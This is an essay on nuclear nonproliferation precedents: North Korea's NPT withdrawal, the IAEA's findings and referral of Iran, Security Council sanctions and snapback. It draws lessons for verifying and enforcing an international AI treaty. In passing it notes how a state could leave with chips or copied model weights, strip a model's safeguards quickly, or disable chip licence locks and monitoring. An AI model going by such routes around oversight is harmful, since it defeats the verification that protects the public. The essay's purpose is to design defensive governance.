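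Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, notes that each state judges for itself whether its supreme interests are at risk, and that the treaty names nobody to decide whether it is acting in good faith. He thinks that giving too little notice might not invalidate a withdrawal, because the treaty words the notice as a promise, not a condition, and that the withdrawal might instead have taken effect after three months. Du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, accordingly expected it to take effect on 10 April 2003. VOA reported that when that date passed, Japan still considered North Korea bound by the treaty because North Korea had not followed the proper procedure.

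Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the right to leave has limits. The negotiators took much of the withdrawal clause from the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, but added a duty to notify the Security Council and give reasons. Brazil complained that this would restrict withdrawal, and the Soviet delegate agreed that it would, citing the Council's responsibility for peace. On this reading, the Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions or forbid it, but only if no permanent member objects. In 2003 China and Russia blocked even a statement on North Korea, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

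Governments have never settled whether North Korea left the NPT. The Security Council's 2009 resolution, reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*, demanded that North Korea "retract its announcement of withdrawal", which suggests that it had not left, and also that it "return" to the treaty, which suggests that it had. An IAEA legal sheet from March 2026 still lists the country's 1992 safeguards agreement. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators at the NPT review conference that May dropped their expression of concern about North Korea's programme from the draft and still failed to agree on a text.

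### Building up material, then leaving

A state can get close to a bomb without cheating. The NPT is usually read as allowing members to enrich uranium and separate plutonium, provided they declare the material and keep it out of weapons. The safeguards agreement lasts only while the state belongs to the treaty. A member could therefore accumulate plutonium under inspection, give three months' notice of withdrawal and keep the stock. A well-prepared state could turn that plutonium into bomb parts within three weeks.

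The notice period before a state leaves is useful because inspectors can still see the material while other governments decide what to do. It is much less useful if the state expels inspectors first, as North Korea did.

An AI agency would face a similar danger if a member could install chips and train models under inspection, then leave with both. The table compares how long each state would need after its duties ended, using the earlier example of a training run of 10²⁶ operations on 25,700 chips.

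| What the state has when it leaves | What remains to be done | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium in spent fuel | Separate it and make bomb parts | 1–3 months, if all else is ready |
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Make bomb parts | Up to 3 weeks, if all else is ready |
| 25,700 chips | Complete the training run | 90 days |
| 100,000 chips | Complete the same run | 23 days |
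| Weights of a capable model | Remove its safeguards | Minutes to hours |

North Korea held its first nuclear test three years and nine months after it withdrew, so the nuclear times are minimums for a state that has prepared well. The chip times are also minimums, since developers usually need many smaller experiments before a large run succeeds. But if the treaty controlled only large runs, a state could do those experiments while still a member.

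The two cases differ most in the last row. A government that already holds a dangerous model has almost nothing left to do, and it could copy the weights during the notice period without inspectors detecting it. Three months' warning would still let other countries repair vulnerable software or restrict sales of materials that the model could help someone misuse.

### Making it harder to leave with the means

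An AI treaty could require longer notice of withdrawal than the NPT does, such as a year. In 2004 a panel of former ministers and presidents, appointed by the UN secretary-general, proposed that a notice of withdrawal from the NPT should prompt immediate verification of the state's compliance. An AI agency could also verify compliance immediately, and ban large training runs until the notice expired. The objection is that a government willing to expel inspectors will also ignore a notice period. Governments may also refuse to join a treaty that takes a long time to leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice, and would be unlikely to accept twice that for a technology it considers vital.

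**Duties that survive withdrawal.** In 2004 Germany proposed that equipment and know-how acquired through NPT membership should stay under safeguards permanently, and that a state in breach should not be able to withdraw. France wanted states to remain answerable for breaches committed while they were members. The Security Council affirmed the French principle in 2009 and urged suppliers to require safeguards that would outlast a buyer's agreement with the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*. Duties that survive withdrawal remove the legal benefit of leaving and give other states firmer grounds for sanctions, but a state can still refuse to admit inspectors, as North Korea did while its agreement was plainly in force.

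**Return of supplied hardware.** The same resolution said suppliers should have the right to demand back what they had supplied if a buyer left the NPT or broke its rules. North Korea would have had little to return, because its reactor copied a published British design and its uranium probably came mostly from its own mines. Suppliers would have more to reclaim with imported AI chips, but a departing government would have to hand over hardware it had paid for. The 25,700 chips in the example would fill about 3,200 eight-chip servers weighing more than 400 tonnes, and hospitals and banks might be using them. Suppliers could more easily stop selling replacements, so that the state fell behind as its chips aged, but the state would keep any model weights it had copied.

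Suppliers can also hold back what a state would need to leave successfully. Under the Agreed Framework, suppliers held back key components of the reactors promised to North Korea, which never received them. Russia supplies fuel for Iran's Bushehr power station on condition that Iran returns the spent fuel, so that plutonium does not build up there. For AI, a member could rent chips in a foreign data centre or use a model whose weights stayed abroad. Chips on its own territory could require a digital licence that the agency renewed every few weeks.

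Custody is the strongest of the four remedies because it does not depend on the departing state's cooperation. Importing countries would dislike it, because whoever controlled the licence could shut down their services over an unrelated dispute. The founders could require a vote of the agency's board before anyone withheld a renewal. A chip's owner might also find a way to disable the licence lock, and no hardware yet exists that can reliably prevent this.

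None of this would keep the United States or China in an agreement, because both can make or design their own chips and would not leave their best models in foreign hands. Each would stay mainly because leaving would release the other from its obligations. That works only if each finds out quickly when the other stops complying. Monitoring equipment in their data centres should therefore raise an alarm within hours of being disconnected, and both governments should agree in advance how each may respond.

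## Declaring a breach, as with Iran

Iran, unlike North Korea, has stayed in the NPT and says it obeys its safeguards agreement. The Board has twice found Iran in breach, in September 2005 and in June 2025. Both times inspectors had gathered much of the evidence long before the vote, and the Board then waited months before reporting the breach to the Security Council.

### The hidden sites and the finding of 2005

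In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The secrecy was not in itself a breach, because Iran had not yet accepted the rule, called modified Code 3.1, that a state must report a new plant as soon as it decides to build it, and no nuclear material had arrived at Natanz.

Inspectors found the breaches by tracing uranium. Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes from China in 1991 without telling the IAEA, and had used some of it to test centrifuges in a Tehran workshop. Swipe samples also contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said these had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts, and by 2005 the agency had concluded that most of them probably had come from Pakistan on such parts.

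Mohamed ElBaradei reported the secret import and the tests in November 2003. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, so the Board deplored the breaches without calling them non-compliance. That arrangement collapsed in August 2005, when Iran resumed processing uranium for enrichment. The next month the Board found Iran in non-compliance, citing ElBaradei's 22-month-old report as evidence. It waited 133 days before sending the case to the Security Council.

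The Board has treated other secret nuclear work differently. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched about a fifth of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance, because the amounts were tiny and the country was cooperating. Its alliance with the United States probably helped too. Libya gave up a whole weapons programme that year, and the Board found it in non-compliance but praised it for admitting the work. Non-compliance is the IAEA's only formal term for all these cases, and the Board decides when to use it.

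### What the 2015 deal added, and how it ended

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit enrichment to 3.67% and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg, in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors also gained rights beyond ordinary safeguards. They could monitor uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and Iran applied the Additional Protocol from January 2016. In December 2015 the Board closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons research, after the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated programme until the end of 2003 and found no credible sign of such work after 2009.

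President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. It ended the additional monitoring in February 2021, started enriching to 60% that April and removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022. Inspectors could still count the uranium in declared plants, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made or where it kept them. The inspectors' extra rights came from the deal, not the safeguards agreement, so Iran could withdraw most of them without a formal breach. Modified Code 3.1 was harder to drop, because Iran had accepted that rule in 2003 and the IAEA holds that no state can suspend it alone.

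### Uranium traces at undeclared sites

In 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. IAEA inspectors sampled the site early the next year and found particles of processed uranium. They later found more at a site near Varamin. A third location, Lavisan-Shian, had been razed years earlier, and the agency concluded that Iran had used undeclared uranium there as well.

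The Board passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 telling Iran to explain. In the last, it asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. He concluded that all three places had belonged to an undeclared programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had then kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, when it moved it. The agency doesn't know where it went. The agency also could not account for some of the uranium that Iran had used in metal-making experiments between 1995 and 2000.

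Iran replies that it has declared everything, and that the Board settled questions about its past in December 2015. The dates at Turquzabad weaken that argument, because if the agency is right, Iran was still hiding material there when the Board settled those questions. But the agency cannot tell from a few particles how much uranium there was, and most of the work they are evidence of ended some twenty years ago. Days after the finding, Grossi said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

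### The finding of 12 June 2025

In the resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA's Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material constituted non-compliance under Article XII of the Statute. It separately found, under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons.

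The two articles differ on what the Board must do next. Article XII requires it to report non-compliance but sets no deadline. Under Article 19 it "may" report, after giving the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The Board used this latitude in the same resolution, putting off a decision on "the timing and content" of the report.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next morning. A bombing campaign takes far longer than a day to plan, so the finding is very unlikely to have caused it, but Iran has linked the two ever since. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA and Iran agreed to stop inspections when the attacks started, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

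### Ten significant quantities

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the attacks (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Reuters). At 60%, that stock contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities of 25 kg each. This is why Iran is commonly said to have had enough for ten bombs.

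Iran would still have to enrich it to about 90%, but most of the work is done. In the earlier example of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, a plant has to remove about 988 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 60%, and only four more to reach 90%.

The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site. If so, nobody outside Iran can locate up to 240 kg, or nearly six significant quantities. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored such material. On the day the bombing started, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer. Outside observers cannot tell whether a country that moves uranium is protecting it from bombs or hiding it from inspectors.

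According to an IAEA report from September 2025, the agency told Iran on 30 July that it had missed its own one-month target for checking this uranium. By mid-November 2026 the uranium had gone unchecked for 17 months.

### 454 days between finding and referral

The Board reported North Korea in 1993 and Syria in 2011 on the day it found each in non-compliance. It found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not report it until 9 September 2026, 454 days later. When the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which sponsored the resolutions, asked for a referral, they listed the Board's postponements in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026 (UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)).

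Each time, there was diplomacy to protect or a war to wait out. American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet three days after the finding. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. In March 2026 the Board met just after the United States and Israel again went to war with Iran. A week after the Board's June meeting, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum providing for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final settlement.

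Neither agreement lasted. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement after 72 days, on 20 November 2025, when the Board demanded details of the uranium stock and ordered regular reports, even though the Board had not made a referral. Trump declared the memorandum over after 21 days.

| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance and postponed its report | 19 | 3 (Russia, China, Burkina Faso) | 11 | 2 |
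| 20 November 2025 | Demanded data on the uranium and regular reports | 19 | 3 (Russia, China, Niger) | 12 | 1 |
| 10 June 2026 | Repeated the finding and demanded access | 21 | 3 (Russia, China, Niger) | 10 | 1 |
| 9 September 2026 | Referred Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 (Russia, China, Niger) | 8 | 1 |

The June 2026 figures are official, but the others come mostly from diplomats who described closed meetings to reporters, as in AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) and JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026, but the Board only repeated an earlier finding that month.

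Since abstentions don't count, all four resolutions passed easily, and the sponsors could probably have won a referral in 2025. But they gained support by waiting. The same 35 governments sat on the Board for the last three votes, and over those ten months votes in favour rose by four and abstentions fell by four. Governments that had thought a referral premature could see that Iran still hadn't let inspectors back into the bombed sites.

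The sponsors themselves told the Board that its patience had not improved Iran's cooperation. The EU called the referral crucial to the Board's credibility. Neither explained what an earlier referral would have achieved, given that Russia and China can veto any new measure in the Security Council.

### Who caused the loss of access

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board on the day of the referral that it was blaming the victim. He argued that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible" and that the agency itself had withdrawn for the same reason (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He relied on two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that let a state suspend a duty if performing it becomes impossible or if circumstances change fundamentally. He also said that Iran "has neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations,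 which is hard to reconcile with the July 2025 law.

Russia and China support Najafi. In a joint statement with Iran in November 2026, they said inspections could fully resume once the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had "credible assurances" that they would not return (Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* (2026)). Najafi added that before the attacks the agency had known where Iran's material was "to the last gram", according to TRT Haber's *İran, nükleer denetimlerin durma nedenini ABD ve İsrail saldırılarına bağladı* (2026). He contrasted the Board's silence about the bombing with the roughly ten resolutions that the agency's governing bodies passed after Israel struck an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

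The Western governments answer that the agency sees no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out, and that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement (UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). Inspectors have been ready to return at short notice. The four governments' statement introducing the referral adds that the safeguards concerns behind the June 2025 finding had already been unresolved for more than six years.

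Israel's attack on 13 June 2025 cannot excuse the six years of poor answers about Turquzabad behind that month's finding of a breach. The attack does bear on the referral of September 2026, because by then the Board was also complaining about the missing uranium, and inspectors had been visiting Iran's plants almost daily until the attack. The Board weakened its own case by passing resolutions in November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026 that never mentioned the bombing, although Grossi had reminded it in June 2025 that such attacks break international law.

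Iran's argument that it could not comply is stronger for some duties than for others. Nobody can demand that inspectors enter a collapsed tunnel, but Iran could have listed where its uranium was and sent the list to Vienna. Its real objection is that Israel or the United States might use the list to choose targets. Iran had reason to worry about secrecy. In May 2025 two inspectors took some pages describing the Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna by mistake, and Iran later barred both of them. In November 2026 it protested when the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The IAEA promised to protect what it knew, but its ability to keep that promise depends on its staff and computers.

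### "Cannot verify" and "found diversion"

On 13 November 2026 Grossi reported that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material". The wording, quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, is easy to misread as an accusation. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian text of the report, correctly told its readers that the report did not prove any diversion. If inspectors cannot enter the buildings, Grossi has to write the same sentence whether or not the uranium is still there.

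Grossi reported that Iran had supplied no information about its declared material or sites, apart from the Bushehr power station, where inspections continued. He was "increasingly concerned" about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit for the first time on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any uranium. At the Board's meeting on 18 and 19 November, he proposed gradual, technical steps to bring inspectors back, while the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (The Times of Israel). Iran, Russia and China repeated that the threats had to stop first.

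A state can break its safeguards agreement without diverting nuclear material, by failing to report material or refusing access. Najafi is right that the IAEA has never reported the diversion of "one gram" in Iran, but that does not show that Iran complied. He also argues that a finding of non-compliance requires "credible and verifiable evidence" of a breach, but Article XII does not set a standard of proof. The Board found Syria in non-compliance after inspectors judged it "very likely" that a destroyed building had been a reactor.

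Article 19 rightly puts the burden of proof on the inspected state, because if the agency had to prove diversion, a government could protect itself by refusing to let inspectors in. But the article also lets the Board act against a state that has lost its records in a fire or a war, and the Board's members decide whether to make allowances for that.

### Who would declare a breach in AI

An earlier section suggested that technical staff, not governments, should decide whether a member of an AI agency has broken the rules. Iran's case partly supports this. In 2003 and again in May 2025, the Director General set out the facts on which the Board later based a finding of breach. Between the 2003 report and the Board's 2005 finding, only the diplomacy had changed.

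But officials who made the finding themselves would also be more exposed to accusations of bias. Iran already accuses Grossi of bias, though he only reports what his inspectors saw. An AI agency could instead give the decision to a panel of perhaps nine specialists, chosen for single terms from lists that all members had approved. No panellist would sit on a case involving their own country. The United States and China would each expect the other to influence the panel, so they might accept it only if it answered narrow questions of fact.

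The panel would need different findings for different kinds of evidence. The IAEA uses the single term "non-compliance" for both Libya's confession and Iran's concealment, so governments argue about the word.

| Finding | What the panel would need to establish | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Refused access | Inspectors asked to enter and were still outside after a fixed number of days | An attack, a fire or a genuine danger to staff |
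| False declaration | Chips, power use or logged work differ from the declared figures by more than the measurement error | Clerical mistakes, broken or resold chips |
| Forbidden training run | Logs, a recovered model, or documents and witnesses that agree | Forged evidence, or a permitted run that looks similar |

The first finding could be almost automatic, and it should not imply the third. The panel should be close to certain before it finds that a forbidden run took place, because rivals might respond with sanctions or worse. It could find a declaration false on the balance of probability if the state had a chance to correct it first, since companies will make honest errors in lists of hundreds of thousands of chips.

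An AI agency could apply Article 19's standard to chips and power records, where a cooperative state can pass the test, but not to model weights. Inspectors can show that all of a reactor's fuel is present, so if they are "unable to verify" this, something has gone wrong. However well a company cooperates, nobody can show that it has not secretly copied its model's weights, so an agency that had to certify this would report every member every year.

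### How long an AI agency could wait

The Board's freedom to delay helped diplomacy. It left room for the Cairo agreement, which a referral that week might have wrecked, and gave doubtful governments time to change their minds. But Iran also learned that it could ignore a finding for more than a year without the case even reaching the UN Security Council, and other governments could see this too.

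Delay would do more harm in AI. In 454 days, a state could complete five training runs, one after another, of the size used in earlier examples (90 days on 25,700 chips). If the compute needed for the same result kept falling threefold a year, a 90-day run would need only about 6,600 chips by the end of that time. Even the 133 days of 2005 and 2006 would be enough for one run and half of the next.

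An AI agency could therefore make reporting the default. A finding would go to all members after 30 days unless its board voted by a two-thirds majority to postpone it. Each postponement would last 60 days, and the board could approve one only while inspectors still had access. Governments that wanted more time for talks would then have to obtain access in return. A voting threshold alone would not have prevented the first postponement in Iran's case, because the sponsors of the resolutions wanted it.

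With Iran, however, the rule would have worked badly at first. The attacks drove the inspectors out a day after the finding, and the report would have gone to the UN in July 2025 as if Iran had expelled them. The treaty should specify what happens when somebody attacks an inspected site. It could pause the deadline for access but still require the state to account for its hardware in writing. To keep that account from becoming a list of targets, the state could deposit it in encrypted form and hand over the key once the danger had passed. The state could still lie in the account, but it could not change it afterwards, and inspectors could check it when they returned.

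## Depending on the Security Council for enforcement

When the Board finds a state in breach, as it did with Iran, it has little power to punish that state. The penalties in the Statute mostly hurt governments that want the agency's help. Only the UN Security Council can order stronger measures, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

### What the agency can do alone

Article XII.C of the Statute, in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, lets the Board act against a state that does not fully remedy a breach "within a reasonable time" after the Board tells it to. The Board may suspend assistance from the agency or other members and call for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can also suspend the membership rights, including the vote, of a state that has "persistently violated" its obligations.

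The governments that wrote the IAEA's statute in 1956 expected the agency to supply reactors and fuel, so losing them would hurt a state that broke the rules. Recalling agency supplies could not have affected Iran's enrichment plants, because Iran built its centrifuges itself from designs it bought on the black market. Cutting aid failed with both Iran and North Korea. Suspending a state's membership rights would take away its vote but leave its safeguards agreement in force, and the government might respond by expelling the inspectors. The agency has not suspended Iran or Syria.

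The Council has far stronger powers under the UN Charter. It can order every UN member to stop trading with a state, freeze its assets or refuse it arms, and it can authorise military force. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to veto it can abstain, as China did on North Korea in 1993.

### Six referrals since 1993

The table leaves out two earlier reports, on Iraq and Romania. The Council had already imposed its own terms on Iraq in resolution 687, and Romania's new government had itself disclosed its predecessor's secret nuclear work.

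| State | Referral | What the Council did | Days to first resolution | Days to first sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1 April 1993 | Called on it to comply | 40 | None |
| North Korea | 12 February 2003 | Condemned missile launches in July 2006, and imposed sanctions after a nuclear test that October | 1,249 | 1,340 |
| Libya | 10 March 2004 | Welcomed its disarmament in a statement | None | None |
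| Iran | 4 February 2006 | Ordered it to suspend enrichment, then imposed sanctions | 177 | 322 |
| Syria | 9 June 2011 | Held a closed discussion | None | None |
| Iran | 9 September 2026 | Heard a briefing from Grossi on 27 October | None by early December | None by early December |

The 2003 referral of North Korea was the most damaging failure. The Council discussed it that April and adopted nothing, partly because China was hosting talks with North Korea and did not want to add pressure. It imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and too late to prevent a bomb.

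Libya disarmed without the Council's help. Muammar Gaddafi had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from A. Q. Khan's network, and he gave them up in December 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain, largely to end American sanctions. The IAEA Board reported the case to the Council for information only. In 2011 NATO aircraft, acting under a Council resolution to protect civilians, helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said the earlier bargain had been a way of disarming Libya before attacking it.

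Syria's case reached the Council almost four years after Israel had bombed the suspected reactor. China's ambassador objected to discussing something that no longer existed, and Russia also opposed action. The bombing had made the case less urgent, but Syria had still not explained where the reactor's fuel was.

In Iran's first case, 455 days passed between the Board's finding of September 2005 and the first sanctions. In the second case, it took the Board almost as long even to refer Iran to the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, said some saw the referral as a way to add legal pressure to the American naval blockade of Iran, but he called it "an exercise in futility" given Russian and Chinese opposition (Gauquelin and Zappei (2026), in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*).

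### Sanctions on Iran, 2006 to 2010

In July 2006 the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran refused, and that December the Council banned sales of enrichment and missile technology to the country and froze the assets of people and companies in its nuclear programme. In March 2007 the Council banned Iranian arms exports, and in March 2008 it added travel bans. In June 2010 it banned sales of tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons to Iran, and created a panel of experts to investigate breaches. Russia and China voted for all four rounds of sanctions after softening them. The first exempted the power station Russia was building at Bushehr.

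The sanctions did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. It had one group of 164 centrifuges working in April 2006 and had installed about 19,000 by late 2013. The sanctions did make parts and materials harder to buy, and Russia cited the 2010 resolution when it cancelled a sale of air-defence missiles.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, gives the Council's sanctions too much credit for bringing about the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. American and European measures of 2012 did much more damage, cutting Iran's main banks off from the international payments network and roughly halving its oil exports. The UN resolutions helped by giving European governments a legal basis to go further. Washington also changed its position and accepted that Iran could keep some enrichment. Iran would probably not have signed otherwise.

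### Snapback

In 2015 Iran wanted the UN sanctions lifted, but Western governments feared that if it cheated on the nuclear deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, solved this problem, as a Just Security interview explains. A state that had joined the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not prevent their return. The option was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

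The United States tried to use the Iran nuclear deal's snapback provision to restore UN sanctions in 2020, but nearly all the other Council members replied that it had lost that right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany gave notice under the provision on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan, with nine against and two abstentions (Mishra, in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). It fell five votes short, so it failed without a veto. Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* reports that the Council also rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal a week later. In the Western view, six resolutions came back into force on 28 September. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*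 notes that they again forbid Iran to enrich uranium at all.

Russia, China and Iran say that the UN sanctions were not restored. In a letter, Iran's Mission to the UN argues that the Europeans skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. Russia's ambassador added that the Europeans had broken the deal by imposing their own sanctions. Britain answered that the resolution requires only a notification by a participant that believes there has been a serious breach. The resolution's text supports Britain, and the Europeans say they had begun the dispute procedure in January 2020. *Snapback*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the Europeans were fully within their rights, under a procedure that Iran, Russia and China had accepted.

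Russia also argues that the subject left the Council's agenda when resolution 2231 expired, according to a United Nations transcript. Iran repeated this argument on 2 December 2026, when it rejected a new report by the UN secretary-general on the resolution (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*). But under the resolution, snapback cancels the expiry clause, so the argument works only if snapback had already failed for some other reason.

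Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they have obstructed the bodies that should enforce them. Almost a year later, the sanctions committee had no chair and no experts (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On 17 September 2026, they vetoed an American resolution, supported by 11 members, to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year (Euronews, 2026, *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions*). They could not stop the Council from meeting, because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. It voted 11 to 2 to hear Grossi in October, the same margin as for a meeting on Iran in June (United Nations, *10168th Meeting (PM)*).

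Behnam Ben Taleblu, an American supporter of the sanctions, told RFE/RL (2025) he would judge snapback by whether Western governments recreated the panel. By that test, snapback has not succeeded. The sanctions bind governments that already opposed Iran's programme, while China, which buys most of Iran's oil, denies that they exist.

### Bombing as enforcement

The UN Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defence or with the Council's authority. In June 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under IAEA safeguards, although Iraq was not attacking it and the Council had not authorised the strike. The Council condemned the strike unanimously but imposed no penalty. The Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues from Iraqi sources that the bombing turned a hesitant interest in nuclear weapons into a determined secret programme. The strike deprived Iraq of a reactor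 that could have made plutonium, but inspectors missed the secret programme that followed.

Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor is the best example in favor of using force, since Syria has not rebuilt it. But the strike also made the IAEA's work harder. Israel and the United States had not told the agency about the building beforehand, and Syria cleared the ruins before inspectors arrived in June 2008. In June 2025, nearly 18 years after the bombing, the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's agreed to give inspectors access to related sites.

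The evidence from Iran is still incomplete. Andrea Stricker's brief for the FDD, which favours continued military and economic pressure, argues that the American and Israeli strikes prevented Iran from getting nuclear weapons and destroyed much of its ability to enrich uranium. She also reports that more than 9,000 kg of enriched uranium is out of reach at three sites, and that nobody knows whether it survived. Inspectors could measure that uranium before the strikes. Iran now says it will consider requests for access case by case, depending on the security situation, and claims a legal right to suspend all its safeguards duties (Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*, from a pro-Iranian outlet).

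Other governments can compare Iran with North Korea, which expelled its inspectors, built weapons and has not been bombed, and may conclude that nuclear weapons protect a state better than inspections do. The Council has not corrected this impression. According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), vetoes have also blocked efforts in the Council to end the war that began in February 2026.

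### Goldschmidt's plan for automatic measures

Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's Safeguards Department from 1999 to 2005, wanted the Council to choose its response before it knew who the offender would be. While at the Carnegie Endowment, he proposed a single binding resolution that would name no country and apply whenever the agency reported non-compliance. The state would have to give inspectors more access than the Additional Protocol requires, until they were satisfied that it had declared everything. It would also have to suspend enrichment and plutonium separation. If it refused, all other states would have to stop military cooperation with it. If a state left the NPT after a breach, safeguards would continue on the material and equipment it already had.

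Governments may find a general rule easier to accept than a penalty aimed at an ally, and the loss of arms supplies would hurt a government more than its people. The Council has never adopted Goldschmidt's plan, though it has passed general rules before. In 2004 it required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

In September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, the Council unanimously decided that it would impose measures if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again. But those measures still needed another vote, and in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed the sanctions that the United States, Britain and France proposed for later attacks. A rule of Goldschmidt's kind would therefore have to contain the penalty itself, as snapback did.

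Automatic penalties would also move the political fight to the IAEA's Board. If a finding of non-compliance automatically stopped arms sales, the state's suppliers would lobby much harder against it. The Board already took 454 days over a referral that had no automatic consequences.

### When the offender holds a veto

In nuclear cases, the permanent members use the veto to protect allies and customers rather than themselves, because they are exempt from compulsory safeguards. With an AI agency, the United States and China could veto any Council response to reports about their own laboratories. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions. Smaller states would also have partial protection. If an American company trained a forbidden model in a Gulf state, for example, the United States would have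 reason to shield that state.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, makes a related point in his essay on Iran. He argues that an "IAEA for AI" would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality, but that the IAEA largely had both when Israel attacked in June 2025, and "bombs are still falling". An AI agency could therefore help governments agree on minimum rules, but it couldn't tell them what to do about a state that refused to follow them. Brundage also describes a "last mile" that is hard for inspectors to cover. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder to establish than how much uranium it has enriched. For AI, he thinks an agency could monitor the ten largest data centres but would struggle to monitor the top hundred, or to detect a company quietly switching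 off a safety feature.

Brundage's example shows that good inspection can't prevent a war between governments that disagree about what its findings mean. It is weaker evidence against combining inspection with agreed limits. He thinks it plausible that the 2015 deal, which aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, would have averted the crisis if it had survived.

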